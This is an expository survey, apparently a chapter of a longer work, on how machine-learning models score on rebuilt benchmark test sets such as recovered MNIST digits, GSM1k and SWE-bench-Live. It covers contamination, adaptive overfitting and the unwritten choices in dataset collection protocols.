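MNIST, which dates from 1994, is a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits from a larger archive at NIST, the US standards institute. Its makers prepared 60,000 test images but distributed only 10,000, possibly because computers of the time handled large files slowly. The other 50,000 were lost until Yadav and Bottou (2019) recovered them in *Cold Case*. The original makers chose these digits and no developer could have tuned a model to them, so they come close to a test set held in reserve, which CIFAR-10 and ImageNet lack.

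The published account of how the makers prepared the images is two paragraphs long and vague about cropping, scaling and centring. Yadav and Bottou wrote a program that followed this account, then matched the program's output to the published training images. They studied the worst matches, corrected the program and repeated the process several times. One correction concerned an extra image of a zero, which turned out to be a duplicate that the makers had removed. Yadav and Bottou used only training images to make these corrections, so the 10,000 published test images could serve as a check. LeNet-5, an early convolutional network, misclassified 0.82% of the published test images and 0.81% of the reconstructed versions of the same images, so the reconstruction adds no measurable error.

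The table gives error rates for models trained on the original MNIST training set.

| Method | Error on the published 10,000 (%) | Error on the recovered 50,000 (%) | Accuracy drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 2.95 | 3.19 | 0.24 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 1.61 | 2.02 | 0.41 |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82 | 1.08 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| VGG-11 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
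| Three networks combined (best model) | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.08 |

Every method does worse on the recovered digits, but the loss is small even after allowing for how close the models' accuracy is to 100%. VGG-11 makes 43% more mistakes on the recovered digits, whereas the best CIFAR-10 model makes nearly three times as many on CIFAR-10.1 as on the original test set. On the probit scale, accuracy falls by about 0.10 units for LeNet-5 and 0.12 for VGG-11, roughly a third of the drop for the ImageNet models.

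Yadav and Bottou conclude that repeated use has made results on the old test set slightly too optimistic, though far less than people had feared. But the published test set may also have been slightly easier from the start. About half of its digits come from high-school students, apparently chosen at random, while the rest are a consecutive block written by only 48 Census Bureau employees. The recovered set has about the same share of student handwriting, but its employee half must come from several times as many people. If those 48 employees wrote more neatly than their colleagues, that would explain some of the loss. The nearest-neighbour result fits this explanation, because that method has little to tune. Chance could also account for much of the difference, since the 95% intervals for LeNet-5, 0.82 ± 0.2 and 1.08 ± 0.1, overlap.

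The ranking of the models hardly changed, and Yadav and Bottou give a statistical reason why rankings can stay valid much longer than absolute scores. When two classifiers run on the same images, only the images that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the comparison. Suppose one classifier makes 200 mistakes on 10,000 images and another makes 170. Only the first is wrong on 40 images, and only the second is wrong on 10. Chance would typically produce a difference of about √(40 + 10), or 7, and the actual difference is 30. The second classifier would still count as better, at 95% confidence, if this were one of 4,545 such comparisons. But after only 50 experiments, the margin of error on the first classifier's error rate is already half a percentage point, more than the 0.3-point gap between the two.

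### New questions about Wikipedia

SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, appeared in 2016. Each item is a passage from Wikipedia and a question whose answer is a run of words in the passage. Researchers usually score the answers by F1, which gives partial credit. It combines precision, the share of the model's words that belong to the recorded answer, with recall, the share of the recorded answer's words that the model found:

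F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the recorded answer is "Robert F. Kennedy" and the model returns "Kennedy", precision is 1, recall is 1/3 and F1 is 0.5.

Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, built a new SQuAD test set of 7,938 questions. Two of the four had also worked on ImageNetV2, but they could follow much more of the original procedure for SQuAD. They drew 48 articles at random from the same list of 10,000 that SQuAD's makers had used, took the text as it stood around June 2016, when SQuAD came out, and processed it with the makers' own code. Mechanical Turk workers then wrote and answered questions with the same screens, instructions, qualifications and time limits as before, for the same hourly pay adjusted for inflation. The two differences they report are that Daemo, a crowdsourcing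 platform used for the original, had since closed, and that each worker handled at most five paragraphs instead of a whole article.

They ran more than 100 models from SQuAD's public leaderboard, each with the settings its developers had submitted. F1 was slightly lower on the new Wikipedia set than on the original, by 1.5 points on average, and the two scores were within 2.7 points for 95% of the models. The table also includes a test set the same team made from Amazon product reviews.

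| Participant | Original SQuAD (F1) | New Wikipedia set (F1) | Amazon reviews (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.1 | 92.4 | 92.1 |
| XLNet (best model) | 95.1 | 92.3 | 81.7 |
| BERT-Large | 92.7 | 90.8 | 80.8 |
| BiDAF, AllenNLP version | 77.2 | 76.5 | 56.2 |

Miller and colleagues find no evidence of adaptive overfitting, because the scores on the two Wikipedia sets lie close to a line and the later models' scores don't level off. However, the line has a slope of 0.92, and tuning would produce a slope below 1. BiDAF lost 0.7 points and XLNet lost 2.7, and on the probit scale XLNet's loss was about ten times BiDAF's. If tuning caused XLNet's extra loss, it would account for about 2 of the 18 points that separate the two models.

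The human scores make tuning a less likely explanation. After practising on 500 training questions, the team's members answered about 1,000 questions from each set and lost the same 2.7 points as XLNet, though nobody had tuned them to a leaderboard. Perhaps the new recorded answers vary more in how much detail they include, which would lower scores most for anyone whose answers were nearly perfect before. The builders found that removing malformed questions and answers by hand changed little, but that wouldn't remove reasonable answers that are longer or shorter than usual.

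Scores on SQuAD's development set are further evidence against tuning as the cause of the loss. This set has public answers, and developers had used it heavily to choose between models, but scores on it closely matched those on the hidden test set. The three exceptions were models that had been trained directly on the development questions.

The team also used the whole procedure to build test sets from New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. These sets show the effect of changing the source while collecting questions the same way, so they aren't reproductions. Models lost an average of 3.8 F1 points on the newspaper articles, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon, while people lost 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0. The team tried to predict the models' losses from the types of answers, how much a question's grammar differed from that of the sentence containing its answer, and the kind of reasoning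 required. None of these explained more than a small part of the losses, and, as with photographs, the team couldn't say what in the material made it harder for models.

### News from 1996 and from 2020

CoNLL-2003 tests named entity recognition, the task of finding names in text and sorting them by type. *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task* (Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder) gives an example in which "Ekeus" is a person, "U.N." an organisation and "Baghdad" a location. A fourth type covers all other names. The English test set consists of Reuters news articles, nearly all from 5 to 7 December 1996.

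In *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?*, Liu and Ritter (2022) built a new test set, CoNLL++, from Reuters articles published over three days in December 2020. It has about 46,000 words, roughly as many as the original. It contains fewer names because the original includes many tables of sports results, but leaving out those tables did not affect the models' scores.

The two authors labelled the new articles themselves and mixed in old ones to check whether their labels followed the original conventions. Their labels for the old articles matched the published ones with an F1 of 95.46, slightly higher than the best automatic tagger's score at the time. A change in how articles were labelled is therefore unlikely to explain a large drop.

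They then trained more than 20 kinds of model on the original 1996 training data. On the 2020 articles, the change in F1 ranged from −20.25% to +1.10% of each model's original score. To test for overuse of the old test set, they also pooled all the original articles, randomly divided them again into training, development and test sets, and retrained the models.

| Model | Change in F1 on 2020 news (%) | Change in F1 on the new split of old news (%) |
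|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM-CRF | −20.25 | +2.53 |
| Flair | −5.57 | +0.76 |
| BERT-Large | −2.01 | +0.47 |
| RoBERTa-Large | +0.64 | +0.38 |
| LUKE-Large | +1.10 | +1.87 |

Almost every model did better on the new split than on the original test set. One would expect the opposite if developers had tuned their designs to the old test articles. Liu and Ritter note that they made only one such split, which may happen to be easy. It is probably also a little easier because dividing the pool at random can put two reports of the same event on opposite sides of the split, whereas the original test articles cover three particular days.

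The evidence that passing time caused the drop comes from retraining on newer text. Modern taggers are first pretrained on large amounts of unlabelled text, then trained on labelled examples. Flair and ELMo, two older pretrained components, were originally trained on news from 2007 to 2011. Liu and Ritter retrained them on the same amount of news from 2016 to 2019. The ELMo tagger's F1 rose from 87.1 to 90.8 on the 2020 articles and hardly changed on the 1996 articles, which cut the loss from 5.7% to 1.4%. Flair's loss fell from 5.6% to 2.7%, but more than half of that improvement came from a lower score on the old articles. In an experiment with RoBERTa, a newer network, the year of the additional pretraining text had a correlation of 0.55 with the change in F1.

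Time can't be the only cause, because taggers pretrained on recent text still differed in how much accuracy they lost. Liu and Ritter found that larger models of the same design usually lost less, and that transformers, such as BERT and RoBERTa, lost less than older designs. These advantages tend to occur together, since newer models are often larger and pretrained on newer text.

The ranking of models also changed more here than it did for images. T5-Large rose 11 places, and several older taggers fell seven or eight. The slope of new F1 against old was 2.7, which Liu and Ritter take as evidence against tuning. But the slope is that steep mostly because the newer models do much better on recent news, and that improvement could easily hide a small amount of tuning.

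### Contamination

Developers of the image classifiers from 2019 mostly knew what was in their training sets, and copies of test images could get in only by accident. Large language models learn from text gathered across much of the web, where benchmark questions and their answers appear. Researchers call it contamination when a model's training data includes test items. The three SQuAD models trained on the development set were contaminated deliberately.

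A simple calculation shows what contamination does to a score. Suppose a model would answer a share a of new questions correctly and has memorised a share c of the old ones. If it always gets the memorised ones right, its accuracy on the original test set is

c + (1 − c) × a

and the inflation is c × (1 − a). With 12% of the test set memorised, a model whose true accuracy is 36% gains 7.7 points, but one whose true accuracy is 93% gains only 0.8, because it would have answered most of the memorised questions correctly anyway. A strong model can therefore show almost no drop on new questions even if its training data contained the test.

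Despite the usual argument, a slope above 1 in a plot of new accuracy against old accuracy is also no evidence against contamination that affects all models. If all models had memorised the same share c, the slope would be 1/(1 − c), or 1.14 in this example. Weaker models would lose more points than stronger ones, just as they do when the new items are harder.

Contamination, like tuning, is part of the adaptivity gap in the three-part equation for the accuracy drop. A language model's drop on a reproduced test set can come from memorised answers, tuning, harder new questions or changes in the world since the original was made. To separate these causes, the people building the reproduction need evidence about question difficulty that doesn't rely on models suspected of memorisation or tuning.

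### New school arithmetic

GSM8k, which OpenAI released in 2021, contains about 8,500 word problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In one, the solver must work out how many pages a year James writes if he sends a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced a matching set, GSM1k, which Scale AI commissioned and at first kept private so that it could not enter anyone's training data.

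Paid writers saw three GSM8k problems that took the same number of steps to solve, then wrote a new one that took that many, without help from a language model. The mix of step counts followed GSM8k's. Other people reviewed each problem and solved it without seeing the intended answer, and the builders discarded it if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed every review. The builders then dropped some to match the sizes of the answers in GSM8k, because models do worse with large numbers, leaving 1,205.

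Three checks compared the difficulty of the old and new sets. People who saw four old problems and a new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Fourteen people solved an average of 4.07 old problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 new ones. Two language models from before GSM8k, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, scored about the same on both sets. The last check is weak, at least for GPT-2, because its largest version solved less than 1% of either set and couldn't have done much worse on harder problems.

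The table shows a selection of results in per cent, from the revised version of the paper.

| Model | GSM8k | GSM1k | Accuracy drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd (based on Mistral 7B) | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | 6.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 |
| Mixtral 8x22B Instruct | 87.2 | 84.6 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 |
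| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | −0.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 |

Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse on the new problems at almost every size. The Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern less clearly. The leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models of the time lost little or nothing. No model depended on memory alone, and even Phi-2 solved half of the new problems.

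The strong models are better evidence about difficulty than GPT-2. If greater difficulty alone explained Phi-2's 6.3-point drop on GSM1k, the same shift on the probit scale would lower GPT-4o's score by about 2.3 points. GPT-4o lost only 0.2 points, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus gained. Contamination fits these scores more easily. Yi-6B-Chat would need to have memorised about 12% of the test set to produce its drop. If GPT-4o had memorised as much, its score would be inflated by 0.9 points, too little to detect with this number of problems. Mistral Large's score did not drop, but its data may still be contaminated, since Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned only its largest model's data. Zhang and colleagues therefore lean towards the view that strong models can solve new problems whether or not they have seen the old ones.

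To look for memorisation directly, Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8k test set. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to lose more accuracy on GSM1k, but the rank correlation was only moderate, at 0.36, and there were exceptions. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but assigned the test text a fairly low probability. Its training used step-by-step feedback on solutions, which may have taught it the style of GSM8k reasoning without exposing it to the problems themselves. The Llemma models, whose public training data includes a few GSM8k problems, lost almost no accuracy. Zhang and colleagues conclude that contamination is probably only part of the explanation. Developers may also have trained models on similar problems, or picked the version that scored best on the benchmark.

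Individual figures deserve some caution because they depend on the prompt. With another standard prompt, Llama 3 8B Instruct's drop shrank from 6.2 points to 2.3, while that of an early version of Gemini 1.5 Pro grew from 0.5 to 3.5. The overall differences between model families remained similar.

### Rebuilt tests of knowledge

TruthfulQA consists of questions that people and models are prone to answer with common misconceptions. In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) rebuilt part of it as Retro-Misconceptions, again without help from language models. They required the new questions to pass four tests. Models that predate TruthfulQA had to score about the same on both sets. Both people and a network trained for the task had to do no better than chance at telling old questions from new. A numerical measure of similarity in meaning had to show no clear difference between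 the sets.

The new set passed, but some of 20 later models scored up to 16 points lower on it than on the original. GPT-3.5 lost 13.1 points, GPT-4 lost 11.1 and Mistral 7B lost 8.5. Haimes and colleagues conclude that the benchmark's public release inflated the original scores, whether through contamination or other choices in development.

That conclusion depends heavily on the first test, but for two of the three older models, the margin of error on the difference between the sets was 7 or 8 points. The older models were also much weaker than GPT-4, and two sets of questions can be equally hard for a weak model but not for a strong one. The researchers tried to offset this by giving the older models examples and allowing them several answers. Even so, a difference in difficulty could account for part of an 11-point drop.

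GPT-4 lost 11 points here but gained about 1 on GSM1k. The kind of question may explain the difference. A model can work out an arithmetic problem, but its answer about a misconception depends on what it has read, which may include discussion of the benchmark's questions once they are public. Memorisation doesn't explain the sizes of the losses in any simple way, though. In an earlier experiment that Haimes and colleagues cite, models had to fill in a hidden answer option from TruthfulQA word for word. Mistral 7B succeeded most often, at 15%, but had the smallest loss of the three.

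*YourBench* (2025) reproduced part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, more loosely, using software to generate new questions for seven of its subjects. Eight models ranked in exactly the same order by average score on the new questions as on the originals. The new questions were harder because the procedure differed from the original, so the results can't be used to estimate how much accuracy models lose on a faithful reproduction.

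### Coding tasks from newer software

SWE-bench measures whether a model can fix problems in real software. Its makers collected problem reports (issues) from twelve public Python projects and the code changes that resolved them. The model receives the project and the issue, and tests check whether its fix works. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that people screened. Developers keep reporting and fixing problems in public software, so anyone can collect newer tasks in much the same way.

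*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) did so with an automated procedure. The best combination of model and surrounding software solved 19.25% of the new tasks, compared with 43.20% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified under the same settings. This drop of 24 points is the largest in this group, but several things changed at once. The new tasks come from many more projects, and people had not screened them as they had the older ones. Unfamiliar projects explain little of the drop, since the success rate was 22.96% on new issues from the original projects and 18.89% on issues from other projects. The lack of screening could explain much more, because a vague issue or a faulty test can make a task unsolvable.

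Results were similarly low on Skywork-SWE, a larger collection of Python tasks. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 20.23% of them. Comparisons like this also depend on the software a model uses to read and edit files, so *SWE-rebench* (2025) tests every model with the same prompts and the same simple program, on a continuing supply of new tasks.

These scores are for models from early 2025, so they are weak evidence of how well the systems of late 2026 write code. Much of the evidence on newer models concerns their memory of the old tasks. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) describes an experiment in which models saw each issue piece by piece and none of the project's code. Every model tested produced specific details not yet in the prompt for more than 65% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and could recall parts of the fix or the tests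 for more than 18%. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) reports that OpenAI found every leading model it examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details for at least some tasks. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, and according to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic screened Claude Opus 4.7's results for signs of memorised problems.

A model may remember a task it could have solved anyway, so *BenchChecker* (2026) estimates how much memory raises scores by removing the tasks it identifies as contaminated. The ten best entries on SWE-bench Verified then lose up to 11.8% of their scores. A loss of that size would take an entry from 70% to about 62%. The loss is more than 20% on tasks that would take a person one to four hours, compared with less than 10% on shorter ones. The earlier formula predicts this, since memory adds most on tasks that a model would otherwise usually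 fail. Scores fall by as much as 55.9% on Multi-SWE-bench, a harder related benchmark whose leading entries used older models.

If contamination had inflated the 43.20% from 2025 by a similar 11.8%, it would account for about 5 of the 24 lost points. The estimate is rough, because the models were different and no screen catches every memorised task, but it suggests that the new tasks were also harder or less well prepared. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) cites a 2024 claim by SWE-bench's makers that an issue's date is unrelated to its difficulty, which they took as a sign that contamination had little effect. The newer results show that this claim is no longer a general reassurance about contamination.

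Faulty tests also make the old scores harder to interpret. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) reports that OpenAI audited 138 tasks its o3 model had failed and attributed 59.4% of the failures to flawed tests. Such tests lower the score of a model that finds its own correct fix, but a model that remembers the original fix would still pass, so flawed tests can increase the advantage a model gets from contamination.

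### Where the loss appears

| New test set | What the builders held fixed | Loss | Builders' explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered MNIST digits | Archive, selection and image processing | 0.1 to 0.4 points | Slight wear from repeated use of the old test set |
| New SQuAD Wikipedia set | List of articles, date of text, code, instructions and pay | 1.5 points of F1 on average | Negligible differences in collection; no sign of tuning |
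| CoNLL++ | News agency, days of the year, length and labelling rules | From 20% of F1 to a gain of 1% | Passing time, above all the age of the pretraining text |
| GSM1k | Style, solution steps and size of answers | Up to 8 points; little or none for leading models | Partly memorised problems, partly other adaptation |
| Retro-Misconceptions | Topic, style and difficulty for older models | Up to 16 points | Public release of the benchmark |
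| SWE-bench-Live | Type of task and settings | 24 points for the best combination | Possibly familiarity with the original projects |

The losses are smallest where the builders could return to the original material and didn't have to judge which items were good enough. MNIST's makers had already chosen the lost digits. For SQuAD, the builders picked articles at random, and workers wrote questions about whatever paragraphs they received. CIFAR-10.1 also drew on the original stock of images, but two people had to choose pictures one by one, and every model lost several points.Just using the same source is therefore not enough to prevent a loss when people select the test items. This pattern rests on a few cases with very different tasks, and MNIST scores are so close to 100% that a large drop there would have meant something had gone badly wrong.

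On language benchmarks, the loss depends as much on the model as on the test set. The same 1,205 arithmetic problems lowered one model's score by 8 points and left another's unchanged, and the same news articles lowered one tagger's F1 by a fifth and slightly raised another's. ImageNetV2, by contrast, lowered every conventional network's score by a similar amount, as one would expect if its images were harder. When only some models lose accuracy, harder test items can't be the whole explanation, and differences in what the models learned beforehand become a more likely cause. For the arithmetic models, the difference is probably exposure to the benchmark or to problems like it. For the taggers, it is largely how recent their pretraining text was.

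## What a collection protocol leaves unsaid, and how much accuracy depends on it

Models lost little accuracy on recovered digits and new Wikipedia questions, where the builders hardly had to judge which items were good enough. They lost much more on photographs, where people chose every image. A written protocol can record whom the original makers hired and what they asked those people to do, but not exactly how good a picture had to be to count as usable, so a new team has to decide that again.

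This matters even to people who will never rebuild a test set. Someone who reads that a model is 76% accurate on ImageNet will probably assume it is about that accurate on photographs of ordinary objects in general. That assumption holds only if the model would score about the same on other collections that fit the same description.

### From a description to a score

A written collection protocol is compatible with many image distributions. Recht and colleagues point out that researchers typically have no precise definition of the distribution behind a benchmark, and that anyone who collects a real dataset makes many choices along the way. Two teams can therefore follow every written instruction and still draw images from different sources. In experiments, one model's accuracy differs among such sources by more than sampling error, so its score on one source doesn't determine its score on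 the others, however many test images there are.

A model that scores 76% on the original ImageNet validation images would score about 64% on MatchedFrequency, 73% on Threshold0.7 and 78% on TopImages if its accuracy changed by the average amounts that Recht and colleagues measured on these three samples of Flickr photographs. Each sample has 10,000 images, so sampling error is less than a point either way. All three can be described as correctly labelled photographs of the thousand ImageNet classes, drawn from the same pool of Flickr candidates and selected by more than 70% of workers on average. A reader who had only this description couldn't tell which of the three scores to expect.

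ImageNet's makers described their rule for selecting images, but it can reasonably be followed in ways that produce different drops in accuracy. They kept an image if a convincing majority of workers selected it. A team applying that rule with its own workers in 2018 might well have built something like Threshold0.7 and reported a drop of 3 points. Recht and colleagues matched their main sample to the votes that the original images received from the same workers. Their sample therefore included pictures that only about half the workers had selected, and the drop was almost 12 points. The later correction for noisy votes implies that if the matching had been exact, the 76% model would have scored about 72%.

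In their first report, Recht and colleagues suggested thinking of a test set as a mixture of easy and hard images. Suppose one model gets 95% of the easy images right and 55% of the hard ones. If a tenth of the images are hard, it scores 91%. If three tenths are hard, it scores 83%. A better model, with 99% on the easy images and 75% on the hard ones, falls from 96.6% to 91.8%. In general, the accuracy drop is

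(increase in the share of hard images) × (accuracy on easy images − accuracy on hard images)

The gap between the two models grows from 5.6 to 8.8 points, so the line through their scores has a slope of about 1.6, close to the slope in the first CIFAR-10 report. The numbers are invented, but they show that a modest change in the mixture can produce drops of the observed size. No protocol sets the share of hard images, and nobody could set it without first working out what makes an image hard.

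Any description in words leaves something open, so many distributions fit the same collection protocol. This matters because the models' accuracy varies so much among those distributions, which isn't true of every classifier. The trained people who labelled both ImageNet test sets were equally accurate on each to within a percentage point, so the choices that nobody wrote down made almost no difference to their accuracy.

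Unwritten choices alone don't explain why accuracy fell. If they only added variation, some reproductions should have been easier than the originals. But models did worse on CIFAR-10.1, CIFAR-10.2 and ImageNetV2, and on average slightly worse on the new digits and Wikipedia questions. Five test sets are not many, and some of the same people worked on several of them, but the pattern suggests a systematic cause. Noisy matching lets in unclear pictures, and tuning to the original test set raises scores only on that set. The original makers also had first choice of the available images, which is partly why Recht and colleagues kept their test sets small.

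### The same pictures and two groups of workers

Two teams measured how often Mechanical Turk workers select the original ImageNet validation images. Recht and colleagues got an average of 71%. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the measurement for *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, they got 85%. Engstrom's team adapted the first team's published code and showed workers the same kind of grid with the same instructions, but ran the task differently.

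| | First team | Second team |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for a grid of 48 images | 10 cents | 20 or 23 cents (the paper gives both figures) |
| Screening of workers | none | more than 95% of earlier tasks accepted |
| Original images of the class in each grid | at least 3 | 10, plus 10 from ImageNetV2 |
| Order of the images | the same for every worker | random for each worker |
| Votes in which a worker judged the same image more than once | 5.6% | none |
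| Mean selection frequency of original images | 0.71 | 0.85 |

The original makers' published account does not settle most of these details, which a researcher could easily regard as administrative. Engstrom and colleagues think screening was perhaps the most important change. They cite a study by Peer, Vosgerau and Acquisti in which 33.9% of unscreened workers failed an attention test, compared with 2.6% of workers who met the same 95% standard. One question on the test asked whether the worker had ever had a fatal heart attack, and 16.4% of the unscreened workers said yes.

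Inattention could account for the whole difference between the first team's average of 0.71 and the second team's 0.85. If some workers marked nothing and the rest behaved like the second team's workers, the share paying attention would be 0.71/0.85, or about 84%, leaving roughly one worker in six idle. But nobody tested this. The second team changed all the conditions at once and only hypothesised that the changes raised the average. The make-up of the grids may also have mattered, since workers who see more good examples of a class may answer differently from those who see mostly poor ones.

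Workers judged old and new images side by side, so the changes in working conditions probably affected both alike and left the comparison between the two test sets intact. But selection frequency does depend on those conditions. The changes moved the average for the original images by 14 points, about three times the 4.5-point difference that the second team found between the original images and ImageNetV2.

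An exact written threshold would therefore not guarantee the same test set. Suppose a protocol requires at least seven of ten workers to mark an image. Among attentive workers, 95% would mark a clear image and 80% would mark a less clear one. The table shows how often each image would be accepted.

| Workers | Clear picture accepted (%) | Less clear picture accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All attentive | 99.9 | 88 |
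| One in six marks nothing | 86 | 56 |

When some workers are idle, the builder loses both clear and less clear pictures, but more of the less clear ones. The remaining images are clearer on average, so models would probably score higher on them. Careless workers can thus produce an easier test set than careful ones under the same rule. A builder who notices that too few pictures are passing might then lower the threshold, which would make the set harder again. Neither the workers' carelessness nor the lower threshold would look like a change in the kind of photographs she was collecting.

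### A difference that networks could barely see

Recht and colleagues didn't depend on anonymous workers to build their new CIFAR-10 test set, and they matched the search keywords closely. An unwritten factor may still have made their images harder, but it would be hard to find by comparing the pictures. The best network they trained to tell the two test sets apart was right only 53.1% of the time, even though it had already learned the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Networks trained from scratch reached 50.3% at most.

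Adding half of the new images to a VGG network's training data hardly helped either. Its accuracy rose from 84.9% to 85.1% in one run and 85.4% in another, but chance differences between training runs are about as large as these gains. The same network, trained only on the original images, had scored 85.3% in the main experiment. Recht and colleagues say this could mean either that the two sources don't differ much or that the network couldn't learn the difference from the images it received.

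The models' scores suggest that there was a difference to find. As the earlier calculation for VGG showed, someone who knows which images a classifier gets wrong can use its mistakes to guess which set an image came from. With equal numbers of old and new images, the accuracy of these guesses is 50% plus half of the classifier's accuracy drop. The weakest random-features model dropped by 15.4 points, which gives 57.7%. The best discriminating network reached 53.1% after training on 3,200 images. Guessing from mistakes has the advantage of requiring the labels to be known, but it shows that the two sets can be told apart more accurately than these networks managed.

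Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, tested how reliably such methods detect a change in the data. They altered the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets in known ways, such as adding noise, rotating images or removing some or all of one class, and counted how often each method detected the change. One method was a domain classifier, a network trained, like those of Recht and colleagues, to tell old data from new. Another, less direct method runs an ordinary image classifier on both sets and compares the probabilities it assigns to each class.

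| New images available | Changes detected by the domain classifier (%) | Changes detected from class probabilities (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21 | 47 |
| 1,000 | 51 | 70 |
| 10,000 | 67 | 79 |

The experiment on CIFAR-10.1 used 2,000 images from each set. Going by these figures, a domain classifier with that much data misses between a third and a half of the changes that researchers made on purpose. Small changes are even harder to detect, and comparing class probabilities found only 54% of those that Rabanser and colleagues classed as small, even with 10,000 images. That method might do better on CIFAR-10.1, because models are on average less confident on reproduced test sets, and lower confidence directly changes the class probabilities.

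Networks can be very good at recognising where a picture comes from when they have more examples to learn from. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024), Zhuang Liu and Kaiming He trained networks to name which of several large image collections a picture belonged to. The networks were usually right, even though the makers of these collections had wanted broad and varied images. The makers gathered and filtered their collections differently, whereas CIFAR-10.1 came from the same stock of thumbnails as CIFAR-10, under the same keywords. The contrast could therefore mean that CIFAR-10.1 is an unusually close match, or that a few thousand thumbnails are too few for a network to learn the difference.

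An easily detected difference between two sets of images doesn't necessarily lower accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues found that MNIST's published training and test digits differ, although most people treat them as a random split. The clearest case was the digit 6, which leans slightly to the right in the training images and is more open and better centred in the test images. The probability of a difference this large arising by chance is less than one in a billion, yet it didn't noticeably harm the classifier. In another experiment, they trained a classifier on photographs of 100 objects taken from one side and tested it on photographs taken from the other. Their methods detected the change, but accuracy didn't fall. With CIFAR-10.1, networks could hardly detect the difference from the original test set, yet accuracy fell by up to 15 points. Checking whether a new test set looks like the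 old one is therefore a poor way to predict scores.

### Whether the missing factors can be written down

The evidence strongly supports the claim that accuracy depends on factors missing from the written protocols. Much less is known about whether a more detailed protocol could capture them. A difference that two teams failed to record might be one that nobody thought to record, such as the average size of the object, or one that is hard to describe briefly, such as many small differences in pose, light and background that each affect a few images.

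CIFAR-10's published protocol doesn't list how many images came from each search term, but Recht and colleagues reconstructed the proportions from the images themselves. Accuracy still dropped by 3 to 15 points on their new test set, which matched these proportions almost perfectly, so something else must have contributed to the drop.

The ImageNetV2 team used their final review to remove many of the differences they could name, such as blurred pictures, very small objects and too many photographs of sharks in museums. They did so because they thought a drop in accuracy caused by something as easy to identify as an excess of black-and-white photographs would not be very interesting. Having removed these differences, they were unsurprisingly left with one that is hard to describe.

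The effect of that review gives a rough idea of how much a fuller description could achieve. One ResNet gained about 4 points between the first and last versions of the test set. The average drop on the final version was almost 12 points, so the drop on the first version would have been around 16. About a quarter of it disappeared when reviewers removed visible faults, including wrong labels. But some of the criteria couldn't be put into a checklist. Reviewers also had to reject pictures that weren't representative of the class or that differed too much from the original images, and another team might apply those criteria differently.

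Selection frequency is the most successful attribute anyone has added so far. By the best estimate, it accounts for 8.1 of the 11.7 points that models lost on ImageNetV2, leaving 3.6. If the original makers had published a precise selection frequency for every image, a later team could have come much closer to the original score. This suggests that at least some of the missing factors can be described.

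Selection frequency, unlike colour, object size or search term, records how people responded to a picture, so it depends on how they were recruited and paid. It also doesn't explain what made the picture hard. Suppose a shop wants to know whether a classifier's ImageNet score will hold for photographs its customers upload. Staff could look through a few hundred uploads and judge whether the objects are smaller than in ImageNet, but they couldn't judge by eye whether 81% or 85% of Mechanical Turk workers would have selected the average picture. To find out, they would have to run the same annotation task under the same conditions and include some original ImageNet images for comparison.

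At that point it would be easier for the shop to label some of its own photographs and test the classifier on them. If the classifier's accuracy is around 85%, about 300 labelled images are enough to estimate it to within 4 points. Rabanser and colleagues propose a way to use fewer. They train a domain classifier to tell the old images from the new ones, pick the new images it recognises most confidently, and have people label only those. If the original model does badly on them, the change is probably harmful. In their experiments, this gave a good approximation of accuracy with a hundredth to a thousandth of the labels. But the method depends on the domain classifier being able to tell the two sets apart, so it would help little with a difference as hard to detect as the one in CIFAR-10.1.

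Deliberately changing a collection protocol can show which part of it affects accuracy. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* (2023), Ali Shirali and Moritz Hardt rebuilt ImageNet as LAIONet by searching a very large web collection for images whose captions matched the ImageNet classes. They chose images by caption alone, whereas ImageNet's workers had looked at each image before accepting it. The images within a LAIONet class were more varied than those in the original, and models trained on ImageNet were less accurate on LAIONet. Shirali and Hardt conclude that people who select images by looking at them favour typical examples of a class.

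LAIONet is not a faithful reproduction, and its results can't directly explain the drop on ImageNetV2, because workers looked at the ImageNetV2 images too. Its results do fit those on the three ImageNetV2 samples, where stricter filtering by people led to higher scores. Together, the two experiments suggest that protocols most need to describe how people filter images. This is also the hardest part to put into words, because a worker who selects the pictures of a whippet doesn't have to explain why she passed over the others.

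### Equal scores and unequal models

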